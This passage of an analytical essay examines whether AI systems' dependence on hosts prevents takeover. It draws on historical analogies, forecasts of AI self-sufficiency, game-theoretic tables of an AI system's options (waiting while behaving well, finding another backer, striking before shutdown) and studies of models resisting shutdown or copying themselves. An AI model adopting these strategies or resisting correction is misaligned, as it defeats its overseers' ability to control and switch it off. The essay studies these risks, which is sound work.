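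Keeping access determines whether a dispersed system grows or dies out. Suppose a system starts with 100 hosts and loses 20 percent of its current total each month. If it also gains 10 percent each month, it will have about 28 hosts after a year. If it gains 30 percent, it will have about 314, provided it does not run out of suitable machines.

A developer that guards its weights well can keep its own model from running outside its control, but it may not be long before outsiders can run models of similar ability. AISI cited estimates that models anyone can download were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. After that delay, outsiders may be hosting a comparable model even if no model has escaped.

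### The warnings of September 2026

Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of new technologies. In the Gulf News article, he describes an AI system that arranges to run on hardware outside its developer's control, where, he says, "there's no one to turn you off". The system might pay a cloud company, or use machines whose owners don't know it is there.

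An AI system that got away from its developer would still be a tenant, and its new host might be able to stop it. A cloud company can cut off a paying customer, as Amazon did with Parler, and an owner who discovers an intruder can shut down the machine. But the developer knows the system best and has the strongest reason to watch it. The new host might not know there was anything to stop, just as a shopkeeper might not know that their bookkeeping agent had rented a server.

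In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), imagined a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under remote control) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

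In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) reported that security specialists disagreed and that Amodei had given few specifics. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said agents could do damage worldwide by compromising just a few widely used software providers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought a takeover of the whole internet was nearly impossible, even for AI agents, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched".

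Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, pointed out that hijacked devices cost a traditional botnet's operator very little, whereas a swarm of AI agents needs models and compute. He called this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A company that supplies the model can monitor the swarm and cut it off. If the attackers use an open model instead, they still have to pay for the compute.

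His point helps to separate two versions of Amodei's fear. Agents might fill the internet with ordinary malicious programs, which could go on doing damage after the last agent stopped. That could be a disaster, but the agents would still depend on their chips as much as before. Or the agents might move onto the hijacked machines, but most of those machines would be too small to run them.

Other sceptics quoted by Gulf News, such as Vishal Misra of Columbia University, blame the Hugging Face attack on lax security. They may be right, but lax security would also let a system move to another host.

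### The Jesuits in Russia

An organisation, unlike a ruler, can be in many places at once, and the Jesuits survived being told to close everywhere. The Jesuits, formally the Society of Jesus, are a Catholic religious order that depended on the pope for its legal existence and on Catholic kings for permission to run its schools and missions. Portugal expelled them in 1759, and France and Spain suppressed them within the next eight years. In July 1773 Pope Clement XIV, under pressure from several Catholic monarchs, dissolved the order, which had about 22,000 members. Governments took its property, and its leader, Lorenzo Ricci, died in a papal prison two years later.

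The pope's decree took effect in each place only when the local authorities published it, and Catherine the Great of Russia refused to allow this. She had recently acquired part of Poland, where about 200 Jesuits lived, and she wanted to keep their schools open. She was not a Catholic, so the pope had little power over her. Frederick the Great of Prussia also resisted but gave in after a few years. In Russia the Jesuits began training new members in 1780 and elected a leader in 1782. Pope Pius VII recognised the Russian branch in 1801 and restored the order worldwide in 1814.

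Fewer than 1 percent of the Jesuits had kept the order going for 41 years. The order could survive as long as one ruler refused to obey the pope. The Jesuits also had written rules and people who could train others, so a small remnant could rebuild the order. An AI system with one willing host could rebuild much faster, because copying weights takes minutes, while training a Jesuit took many years.

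The Jesuits were no more independent in Russia than in Spain but, like de Gaulle, they were safer with more than one backer. When Tsar Alexander I expelled them in 1820, they could survive the loss because the pope had already restored them elsewhere.

Catherine knew whom she was sheltering and expected to benefit. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a government that refuses to join an international shutdown because it wants to keep using the system. It could supply chips and electricity openly, so the system would not have to hide or break into anything. But a very capable AI system might threaten the government that took it in more than 200 priests threatened the Russian empire.

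### Doing without people

An AI system that changes hosts still needs people to make chips and fix cooling pumps. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators who studied the Hugging Face attack, has proposed a test for when that need would end. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes a "completely self-sufficient AI population". This is a set of AI systems, with all the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

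A population of AI systems that stopped being tenants would have to repair its equipment constantly just to keep running. It could add copies for a while by making its software more efficient, but to keep growing it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips and build power plants. Eventually it would need new technology to replace the resources it had used up.

The test depends on what people have handed over to AI systems as well as on what those systems can do. If an AI system could run a power station with robots but people still ran the station, it would stop when they died. Cotra does not expect such a gap between ability and use to last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers would be racing to automate.

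Cotra also separates self-sufficiency from taking power. AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves. But she thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while still needing people for physical work. Tilly's rulers similarly depended on the peasants they ruled to grow grain.

A self-sufficient AI system would no longer need human labour, but it would still be vulnerable to human force unless it had some way to defend itself. Even if robots ran a mine, a chip factory and a power station without human help, an army could seize or bomb all three.

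In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages in the automation of an industry:

- **Adequacy:** machines could produce at least something if all the people stopped working.
- **Parity:** losing the AI systems would slow the industry more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** output would rise if the people left.

Farming has not reached even adequacy after centuries of mechanisation, because tractors and harvesters would sit idle in the fields without people. Cotra thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and may already have reached it. She expects the industries that make chips and electricity for AI to reach it later, which is roughly when self-sufficiency would begin.

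### When it might happen

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it will never happen.

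Lee's caution comes from writing about robots. Six years before the debate, he went to see Starship's delivery robots, which carry lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. He thinks repairs, human labour and thin profits held them back.

Cotra suspects that poor control software is the main reason humanoid robots aren't very useful yet. If so, better AI could get much more work out of bodies that manufacturers already know how to build. Lee is more worried about the bodies, especially the hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up something fragile with the right force, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. But he accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most jobs, perhaps if people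 redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

Reliability is a bigger problem for a population that has to do all its own repairs. If each robot breaks down after seven days of work, and fixing it takes one day of robot labour, including making spare parts, the robots will spend a seventh of their working time on repairs. If fixing it takes more than seven days, they can't keep up, and their number will shrink however clever the AI controlling them is.

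The two disagree less about how fast production could grow. According to Cotra, manufacturers are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. If they made 10,000 in the first year and doubled production every year, the total would pass one million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million robots or more, which is about the same speed, but he doesn't think anyone has a good enough prototype yet.

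Cotra and Lee also disagree about tacit knowledge, the skills that people have but haven't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

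Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on this kind of work because it would be profitable, especially while chips are scarce. She also expects AI systems to get better at working things out from textbooks and experiments. Lee agrees that more chip factories would be profitable, but he suspects that companies have already automated most of the routine work. The remaining workers are there partly to fix machines, which may be the hardest task to automate.

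Neither forecast comes from a detailed model. Lee is probably right that physical products take longer than their early demonstrations suggest, but his evidence comes from businesses with small margins, and chip makers have much stronger reasons to automate. Cotra also thinks very intelligent AI systems might avoid most of the robot problem by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

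### How many people an AI population would need

Lee thinks a weaker milestone could arrive a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. At that point, AI systems would make all the important decisions and use cameras and earpieces to direct people through the remaining physical jobs. He hopes people would refuse to live like this.

Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough to keep AI systems running if millions of robots did the rest. Lee disagrees because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, someone has to be there, and other people have to crawl under buildings to connect cables. He can't say whether the total would be one million or hundreds of millions. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and she wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how the number changes.

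She cares about the number because an AI system that needed only a few hundred people might be able to recruit or coerce them all. This is a good reason to track it, but a small workforce can also be hard to control if nobody is replaceable. Suppose an AI population needs 300 specialists, any one of whom could halt production by leaving. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of leaving in a given year, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one will. A ruler who needs only 600 of his 1,000 officers is less vulnerable to departures, because he can lose 400 and still have enough.

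How easily the system can replace people therefore matters, as well as how many it needs. A worker would have little power over the system if it could talk anyone through the job over an earpiece, and much more if the job took skills that nobody has written down.

### A colony living on salvage

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks AI systems could survive without people long before they could run a modern economy. He imagines that everyone has died and one AI system, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, is running on a chip connected to a solar panel and controlling two robots. The robots can build and repair other robots, and whenever they salvage another chip and panel, the system can run another copy of itself.

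Byrnes points out that solar panels can last 30 years and that chips reportedly last for decades. Homes and data centres hold hundreds of millions of usable chips. The colony couldn't make new ones at first, but it would have plenty of time to learn. It could also use simpler methods than people do, such as drawing circuits with an electron beam. That is too slow to be profitable today, but a colony with no competitors could build huge numbers of the machines.

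The colony could have a very long time. If it began with 100 million working chips and lost 5 percent of them each year, it would still have about 10,000 after 180 years. Old chips might fail faster, but even a much shorter period would allow many experiments.

One critic objected that power grids would collapse within days. That objection doesn't apply to a colony with its own solar panels, and the critic then agreed that such a colony could rebuild industry, though slowly and painfully.

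Byrnes's more important assumption is that the AI system is very compact. A specialised chip today draws about 700 watts, and a 400-watt solar panel averages perhaps 70 watts over day and night, so one chip needs about ten panels, plus batteries. A large model on eight chips would need about 150 panels, which two clumsy robots would have to wire up before the first copy could start.

Byrnes's colony is a useful reply to Lee, because robots don't have to be cost-effective if there is no human labour to compete with. It is less relevant while people are alive, because the colony would be using other people's chips and panels without permission, and the owners could take them back.

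### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) that AI systems might defeat humanity through numbers alone, without being smarter than people. He assumes for the sake of argument that the systems work together against humanity, and asks whether they could win.

His example depends on the difference between the compute needed to train a model and to run it. He assumes that training the first AI system of roughly human ability takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The compute used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. They could earn money to rent more chips, and could research how to run more copies on each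 chip.

The estimate depends heavily on the cost of running a copy. If that cost were 100 times higher, there would be three million copies, still more than the number of people any company employs.

Karnofsky accepts that people could try to unplug the servers, but he thinks a large population of AI systems would probably find some way to protect itself, perhaps with the help of human allies.

But the copies would not start with that protection. In his example, they can all run on the computers that trained the original model, so a single owner might be able to stop all 300 million of them. Karnofsky writes that if the systems' intentions became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers were. He therefore expects the systems to behave well until they have their own property where they can run servers safely. Their numbers would help them more once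 businesses everywhere relied on them, because their owners would then lose far more by switching them all off.

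## What strategies dependence leaves to an AI system

The copies in Karnofsky's example behave well until they have servers of their own, which is a strategy that suits a tenant. The fourth premise of the argument from dependence is that an AI system that understands its position has few workable ways to take power. Whether that is true depends on what such a system could do besides attacking its owner immediately, and on whether real AI systems plan like this.

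### Five courses

If an AI system had a lasting goal of its own and an owner who could switch it off, it could do useful work in return for more compute or wider permissions. It could also wait for its position to improve, try to become harder to replace, look for another backer, or act before its owner cut it off.

| Course | What it requires | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Serve and trade | An owner who keeps rewarding good work | Nothing hidden, if the service is honest |
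| Wait | A goal that outlasts the task, and later versions that share it | Different behaviour when the system believes nobody is checking |
| Become harder to replace | People who let their substitutes lapse | Trial runs without the system that go worse each year |
| Find another backer | Someone with the weights, enough chips and a reason to help | Copies, accounts or payments that nobody authorised |
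| Act before the cut-off | Advance knowledge of the cut-off and some chance of success | Unusual activity soon after the owner plans a replacement |

Acting before the cut-off is the only one of these strategies that is an immediate attempt to take power. Waiting, becoming harder to replace and finding another backer would all make a later attempt easier, mostly by weakening the owner's control over the system. The fourth premise is therefore quite convincing about what a system could do this week, but less convincing about what it could do over the next five years.

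A system could follow several strategies at once, even without meaning to. The factory's purchasing agent, for example, becomes harder to replace as it serves its owner, which strengthens the agent's bargaining position.

Waiting is the hardest strategy to detect, because an honest system and a waiting one leave the same record. But it is also hard to sustain, because developers replace their models often. A five-year plan needs successors with the same goal, and a developer who changes the training might unknowingly ruin it. Finding another backer would solve that problem only for a system that can change hosts, which is much harder for a large model than for a small one.

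### What compliance is worth

Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued compliance at 20. Attempting a takeover has a higher expected value than complying only if the chance of success is above 20 percent. An owner with a good off switch can probably keep the chance well below that.

Now suppose the system thinks its owner is 80 percent likely to replace it soon, and scores replacement at 0. Compliance is worth only 4, a 20 percent chance of 20, so an attempt scores higher than compliance if its chance of success is above 4 percent. The table adds two variations.

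| Situation | Compliance is worth | An attempt pays above |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 20 | 20% |
| 80% chance of replacement | 4 | 4% |
| The same, but the successor shares the system's goal, so replacement is worth 15 | 16 | 16% |
| 80% chance of replacement, and a failed attempt is worth −60 | 4 | 40% |

A failed attempt could be worse than replacement if it led the owner to retrain other instances that were pursuing the same goal.

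An owner's power to switch off an AI system makes resistance less likely to succeed, but it also makes it easy to get rid of a system that has done nothing wrong. Dependence therefore deters resistance only while the system can expect to keep running if it complies.

Whether a system does better to wait depends on how likely it is to survive the delay. Suppose an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success this year and would have a 40 percent chance next year. If the system is 80 percent likely to be gone by then, waiting gives it only an 8 percent chance of success, so it acts now even though it will very likely fail. If it is only 20 percent likely to be gone, waiting gives it a 32 percent chance, so it stays quiet this year. That gives its owner time to find the problem but doesn't remove the problem.

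### Promises that neither side can keep

An owner might respond by promising to keep any system that behaves well, but that promise is hard to make believable. Political scientists have studied a similar problem between states. Since war is destructive, two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In 1995 James Fearon asked why they sometimes don't. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* describes two main kinds of answer. One is an informational problem, in which each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't and has reasons to mislead. The other is a commitment problem, which can cause a war even if both sides know everything.

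Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considers a side that is weak now but will soon be strong. To avoid a fight, it has to promise its opponent a share of what the two sides will have in future. If the shift in power is large and fast enough, it is certain to want to break that promise once it is strong. The opponent foresees this and uses its own strength while it still can.

Suppose an AI system and its owner can together produce 100 units of value a year for ten years, or 1,000 in total. The system has a 30 percent chance of seizing control now, but will have no chance next year, once the owner has a better replacement and better monitoring. A fight would destroy a fifth of the total and leave the winner with 800. The expected value of fighting now is therefore 240 for the system and 560 for the owner.

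A deal that gave the system 250 and the owner 750 would leave both better off than a fight. But only 100 is available this year, so the owner would have to promise the system at least another 150 for later, when the system could no longer enforce the promise. A system that understood this would fight. Prigozhin seems to have reasoned similarly when he rebelled a week before the deadline that would have ended Wagner's independence.

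If the AI system is the one getting stronger, the owner has a reason to act first. The system could promise to stay obedient after it has servers of its own, but nobody could enforce that promise. The promise is also less reliable than a person's, because someone may retrain the system in the meantime and the new version may not keep it.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that in Powell's analysis an advantage from striking first works like a sudden shift in power. A side that holds back becomes weaker because it gives the other side the chance to strike. An owner and an AI system would face this danger if, for example, the owner could stop every instance within a minute and the system could disable the switch in less time. An off switch that the system could not reach would remove the system's advantage from striking first.

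The theory also predicts that a rising side will be patient because its position improves with time, so AI systems would be unlikely to make an attempt while they are gaining strength. But Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War while they were weak and rising, which the models of Fearon and Powell do not predict. An AI system might also act while it is still weak and rising.

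### Rights as a way to make peace last

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes a legal solution to the commitment problem. It considers future systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, can reason strategically and have goals that partly conflict with ours. Existing law would treat such a system as its developer's property. If the system's goals overlapped with the developer's by 40 percent, the developer would want to switch it off or reprogram it, because a system with an 80 percent overlap would be much more valuable. The original system would then have a strong reason to resist.

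They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each side gets 50 if both hold back and 20 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 70 and the other gets nothing. Attacking then brings 70 instead of 50 against an opponent who holds back, and 20 instead of nothing against one who attacks, so both sides attack and get 20 each.

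Salib and Goldstein think that threatening an AI system with punishment would not help much, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. They also doubt that a bare right not to be shut down arbitrarily would work, because people could not credibly promise to keep respecting it as AI systems became more capable, and because such a right benefits one side only at the other's expense.

One proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations already can. People might provide computing power, for example, and get a cure for a cancer in return. No court could enforce an agreement between the two sides not to destroy each other, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue. But each small trade would leave both sides a little better off, and the prospect of many more would give both a reason to keep the peace.

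Suppose trade adds 40 in the made-up example to what each side gets when both hold back. Holding back against a peaceful opponent then brings 90, compared with 70 from attacking. Attacking is still the better reply to an attack, so peace lasts only if each side expects the other to keep it. Contracts would have to create that expectation as well as the extra wealth.

Salib and Goldstein accept that catastrophic conflict could still happen in many ways. Their criticism of a bare right also applies partly to contract rights, because a legislature that grants them can repeal them. It would be tempted to do so if owning AI systems outright became more profitable than trading with them. Some US states have already denied AI systems legal personhood.

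Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that, because of comparative advantage, they could have something to sell for longer than many expect, even if AI systems become better than people at everything. If an hour of an AI system's time is worth $1,000 in research, the system gains by paying a person $20 to do an hour's filing that it could do faster itself. This argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the $20 would be enough to live on, or why a system strong enough to take the person's land and electricity would buy them instead.

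Property is the bigger concern for the argument from dependence. If people let an AI system own its servers, they would give up their easiest way of stopping it. The same law could remove both a reason for seizing power and one of the main obstacles to it. The proposal looks safer if AI systems can earn money and hire compute but can't own the machines they run on, although that would also give them less reason to trust the arrangement.

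### Accepting switch-off out of uncertainty

A system might also accept being switched off for reasons unrelated to weakness. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors published in 2017, a robot is trying to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person knows which case it is and will stop the robot only when the action is bad, letting the person decide is worth 6. The robot gains from leaving the off switch alone, because if the person decided to press it, the robot would learn that it was about to make a mistake.

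People make mistakes too, but in this example the robot does better by deferring as long as the person is wrong less than 40 percent of the time. If the robot were 95 percent sure that the action was good, it would defer only to someone who was wrong less than 5 percent of the time. The incentive to defer therefore shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, even though it could still be wrong.

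A system that complies because it is weak, as in the decision example, may stop complying when it finds another host. In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it is still unsure what people want, and it would have the same reason to defer even if it owned a data centre. But this result assumes that the robot's goal is to give people what they want, and much of the worry about AI is that developers don't know how to ensure this.

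In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) compares an agent to his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and would prefer to eat it, but drops it when asked. The dog does this without having to be convinced that it would lose a fight. An agent might similarly prefer to keep working and still prefer to stop once someone asks.

### Whether power is useful for almost any goal

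The decision example assumed that a system would value taking power. The usual justification is that power helps with almost any goal, so a system will probably seek it whatever its goal is. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) tests this argument mathematically for agents that always choose the option with the best average result by their own standards.

Tarsney measures power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. He imagines an agent whose goals we know nothing about, except that it isn't indifferent to everything. If one position offers every option that another does and more, this agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more options. If that position extends the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or compute might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually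 counts as a gain in power too, because a destroyed agent has no options.

Most real choices give an agent more of one kind of power and less of another. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out, leaving the other three equally likely, or give its favourite a 50 percent chance, leaving the others a sixth each. An agent that is happy with any outcome but one will rule that one out, which guarantees success. An agent that wants only one outcome will take the 50 percent chance, because ruling out another would give it only one in three. Unless we know an agent's goals, we can't rank the two options by power in a way that predicts its choice.

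Tarsney therefore thinks the usual claim about power-seeking contains some truth but may not predict much. It is most useful for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which nearly any goal would make attractive. It is less useful when no agent can hope for such power, and seeking power is risky and closes off other good options. An AI tenant that many hosts can evict is in the second position. This partly supports the fourth premise, but the support would weaken if the system's chances of gaining such power improved.

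He doesn't claim that developers will produce AI systems with random goals. Training is meant to produce particular goals, and Thorstad adds that a system may have several, including respect for what people want, which could outweigh its interest in staying on. He also points out that a catastrophe would set back a great many goals, so an agent with such a goal would have a reason to let people stop it from causing a catastrophe.

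Current models may not have goals stable enough for long plans. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options from five models while the models did tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. Broad rankings across different subjects mostly held from task to task, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a factor of about 2.5 in the median case. Choices about self-preservation were among the more sensitive to the task.

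If two instances of a model value their own survival differently because one is writing an essay and the other a video script, they would be unreliable partners in a plot. However, the experiment involved only hypothetical choices, and an agent that works towards one objective for weeks might be more consistent.

### Tempting a system administrator

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of an isolated Linux computer and looked for power-seeking, defined as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what a task needed. Each run consisted of ten consecutive maintenance tasks of up to 25 steps each. The tasks made power-seeking look advantageous but never required it. For instance, a model asked to set up secure logins could also add one for itself.

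The instructions had four versions. One included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 percent of the tests by the end, another included a notice that people would review its work for shortcuts, a third included both, and the fourth included neither. Ten runs of each version per model made 2,800 tasks in total.

An AI judge flagged 51 of them, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those. After correcting for the judge's errors, Azarm and colleagues estimated rates from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They attributed some of the Gemini cases to confusion, since the model tended to start queued tasks before anyone had assigned them. When they explicitly told a model to seek power, the judge flagged it every time.

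The planner in the decision example should become more dangerous when threatened with termination. In SysAdmin, the judge flagged 2 percent of tasks without either warning and 1 percent with the termination threat alone. The difference is seven tasks, too few to show that threats make models safer, but the result gives no evidence that they make models worse. Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the threat by going back to repair earlier failures, and it did so openly, writing "I'm at 69%" before it tried to get above the threshold.

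The low rates of resistance to shutdown exclude refusals to abandon a task, which Azarm and colleagues counted separately as resistance to a change of goal. In some runs, they sent the model a security alert, with the correct code, telling it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts, usually because it took them for an attempt to trick it. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs and once asked for a signed message instead. Counting these refusals as resistance to shutdown would make the rates much higher.

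SysAdmin can't show what a model would do with a real chance of gaining power, or over a job lasting weeks. A system waiting for a better opportunity would have scored zero. Power-seeking was about nine times as common in tasks of 16 to 20 steps as in tasks of five or fewer, which is a reason to test longer jobs. Human reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks the judge had passed, and newer models may behave differently.

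### Telling a model to stop

GPT-5.2's request for a signed message was reasonable, since a stranger could also tell an agent to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool for checking whether a shutdown request came from their operator. They inserted requests at different points in recorded software work, using two standard sets of tasks and a collection of real developers' sessions. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, including several newer than those in SysAdmin.

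The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one standard set, 3.6 percent on the other and 1.4 percent in the real sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 percent. The highest failure rate was 11.7 percent, for the open model Qwen 3.8 27B.

Without the checking tool, non-compliance on the harder standard set rose to 47.5 percent for Qwen and from zero to 23 percent for Fable 5. But these two models were the best at ignoring fake requests that the researchers had hidden in files. Fable 5 stopped for one of 32 fakes and Qwen for none, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. Much of the apparent resistance therefore seems to be caution about who is giving the order, and an owner can reduce it by making real orders easy to verify.

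Some agents carried on even after verifying the request. They mostly gave reasons related to the work, such as that the task came first or was nearly finished. When a budget warning also told Kimi K3 to stop, it took the warning as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the real sessions, 18.5 percent of the failures came from agents that agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. None of this looks much like a plan to gain power, though the agents' stated reasons may not be their real ones.

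Thorstad describes an earlier experiment with more alarming results, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut this rate to 2 percent or less for the OpenAI models but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the instruction took priority over everything else.

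A team at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether if the instructions told them how to shut themselves down. They also stopped when they learned they were being shut down so that a more capable system could wipe them out and replace them. That news would give the planner in the decision example its strongest reason to resist, but these models apparently took it as a good reason to stop, so they were probably trying to finish the maths problems rather than to survive.

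*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) presents a more worrying picture, arguing that separate groups of researchers have reached similar results with different methods. In one example, OpenAI's o1 had a strong goal and found messages suggesting that it would be replaced. In about 2 percent of tests, it tried to copy itself and interfere with the new system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two other studies and rates both as weak evidence of self-preservation. In one, the model could keep its goal only by doing something harmful, so it may simply have been solving the problem it faced.

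ShutdownMod avoids that kind of artificial choice, but it has its own limits. It recorded each agent's reply without carrying out any commands, and it tested only the goals in the agents' instructions, so it might have missed a goal that a model had picked up in training. Because it began with the shutdown request, an agent that had talked its operator out of ever sending one would also have got a perfect score.
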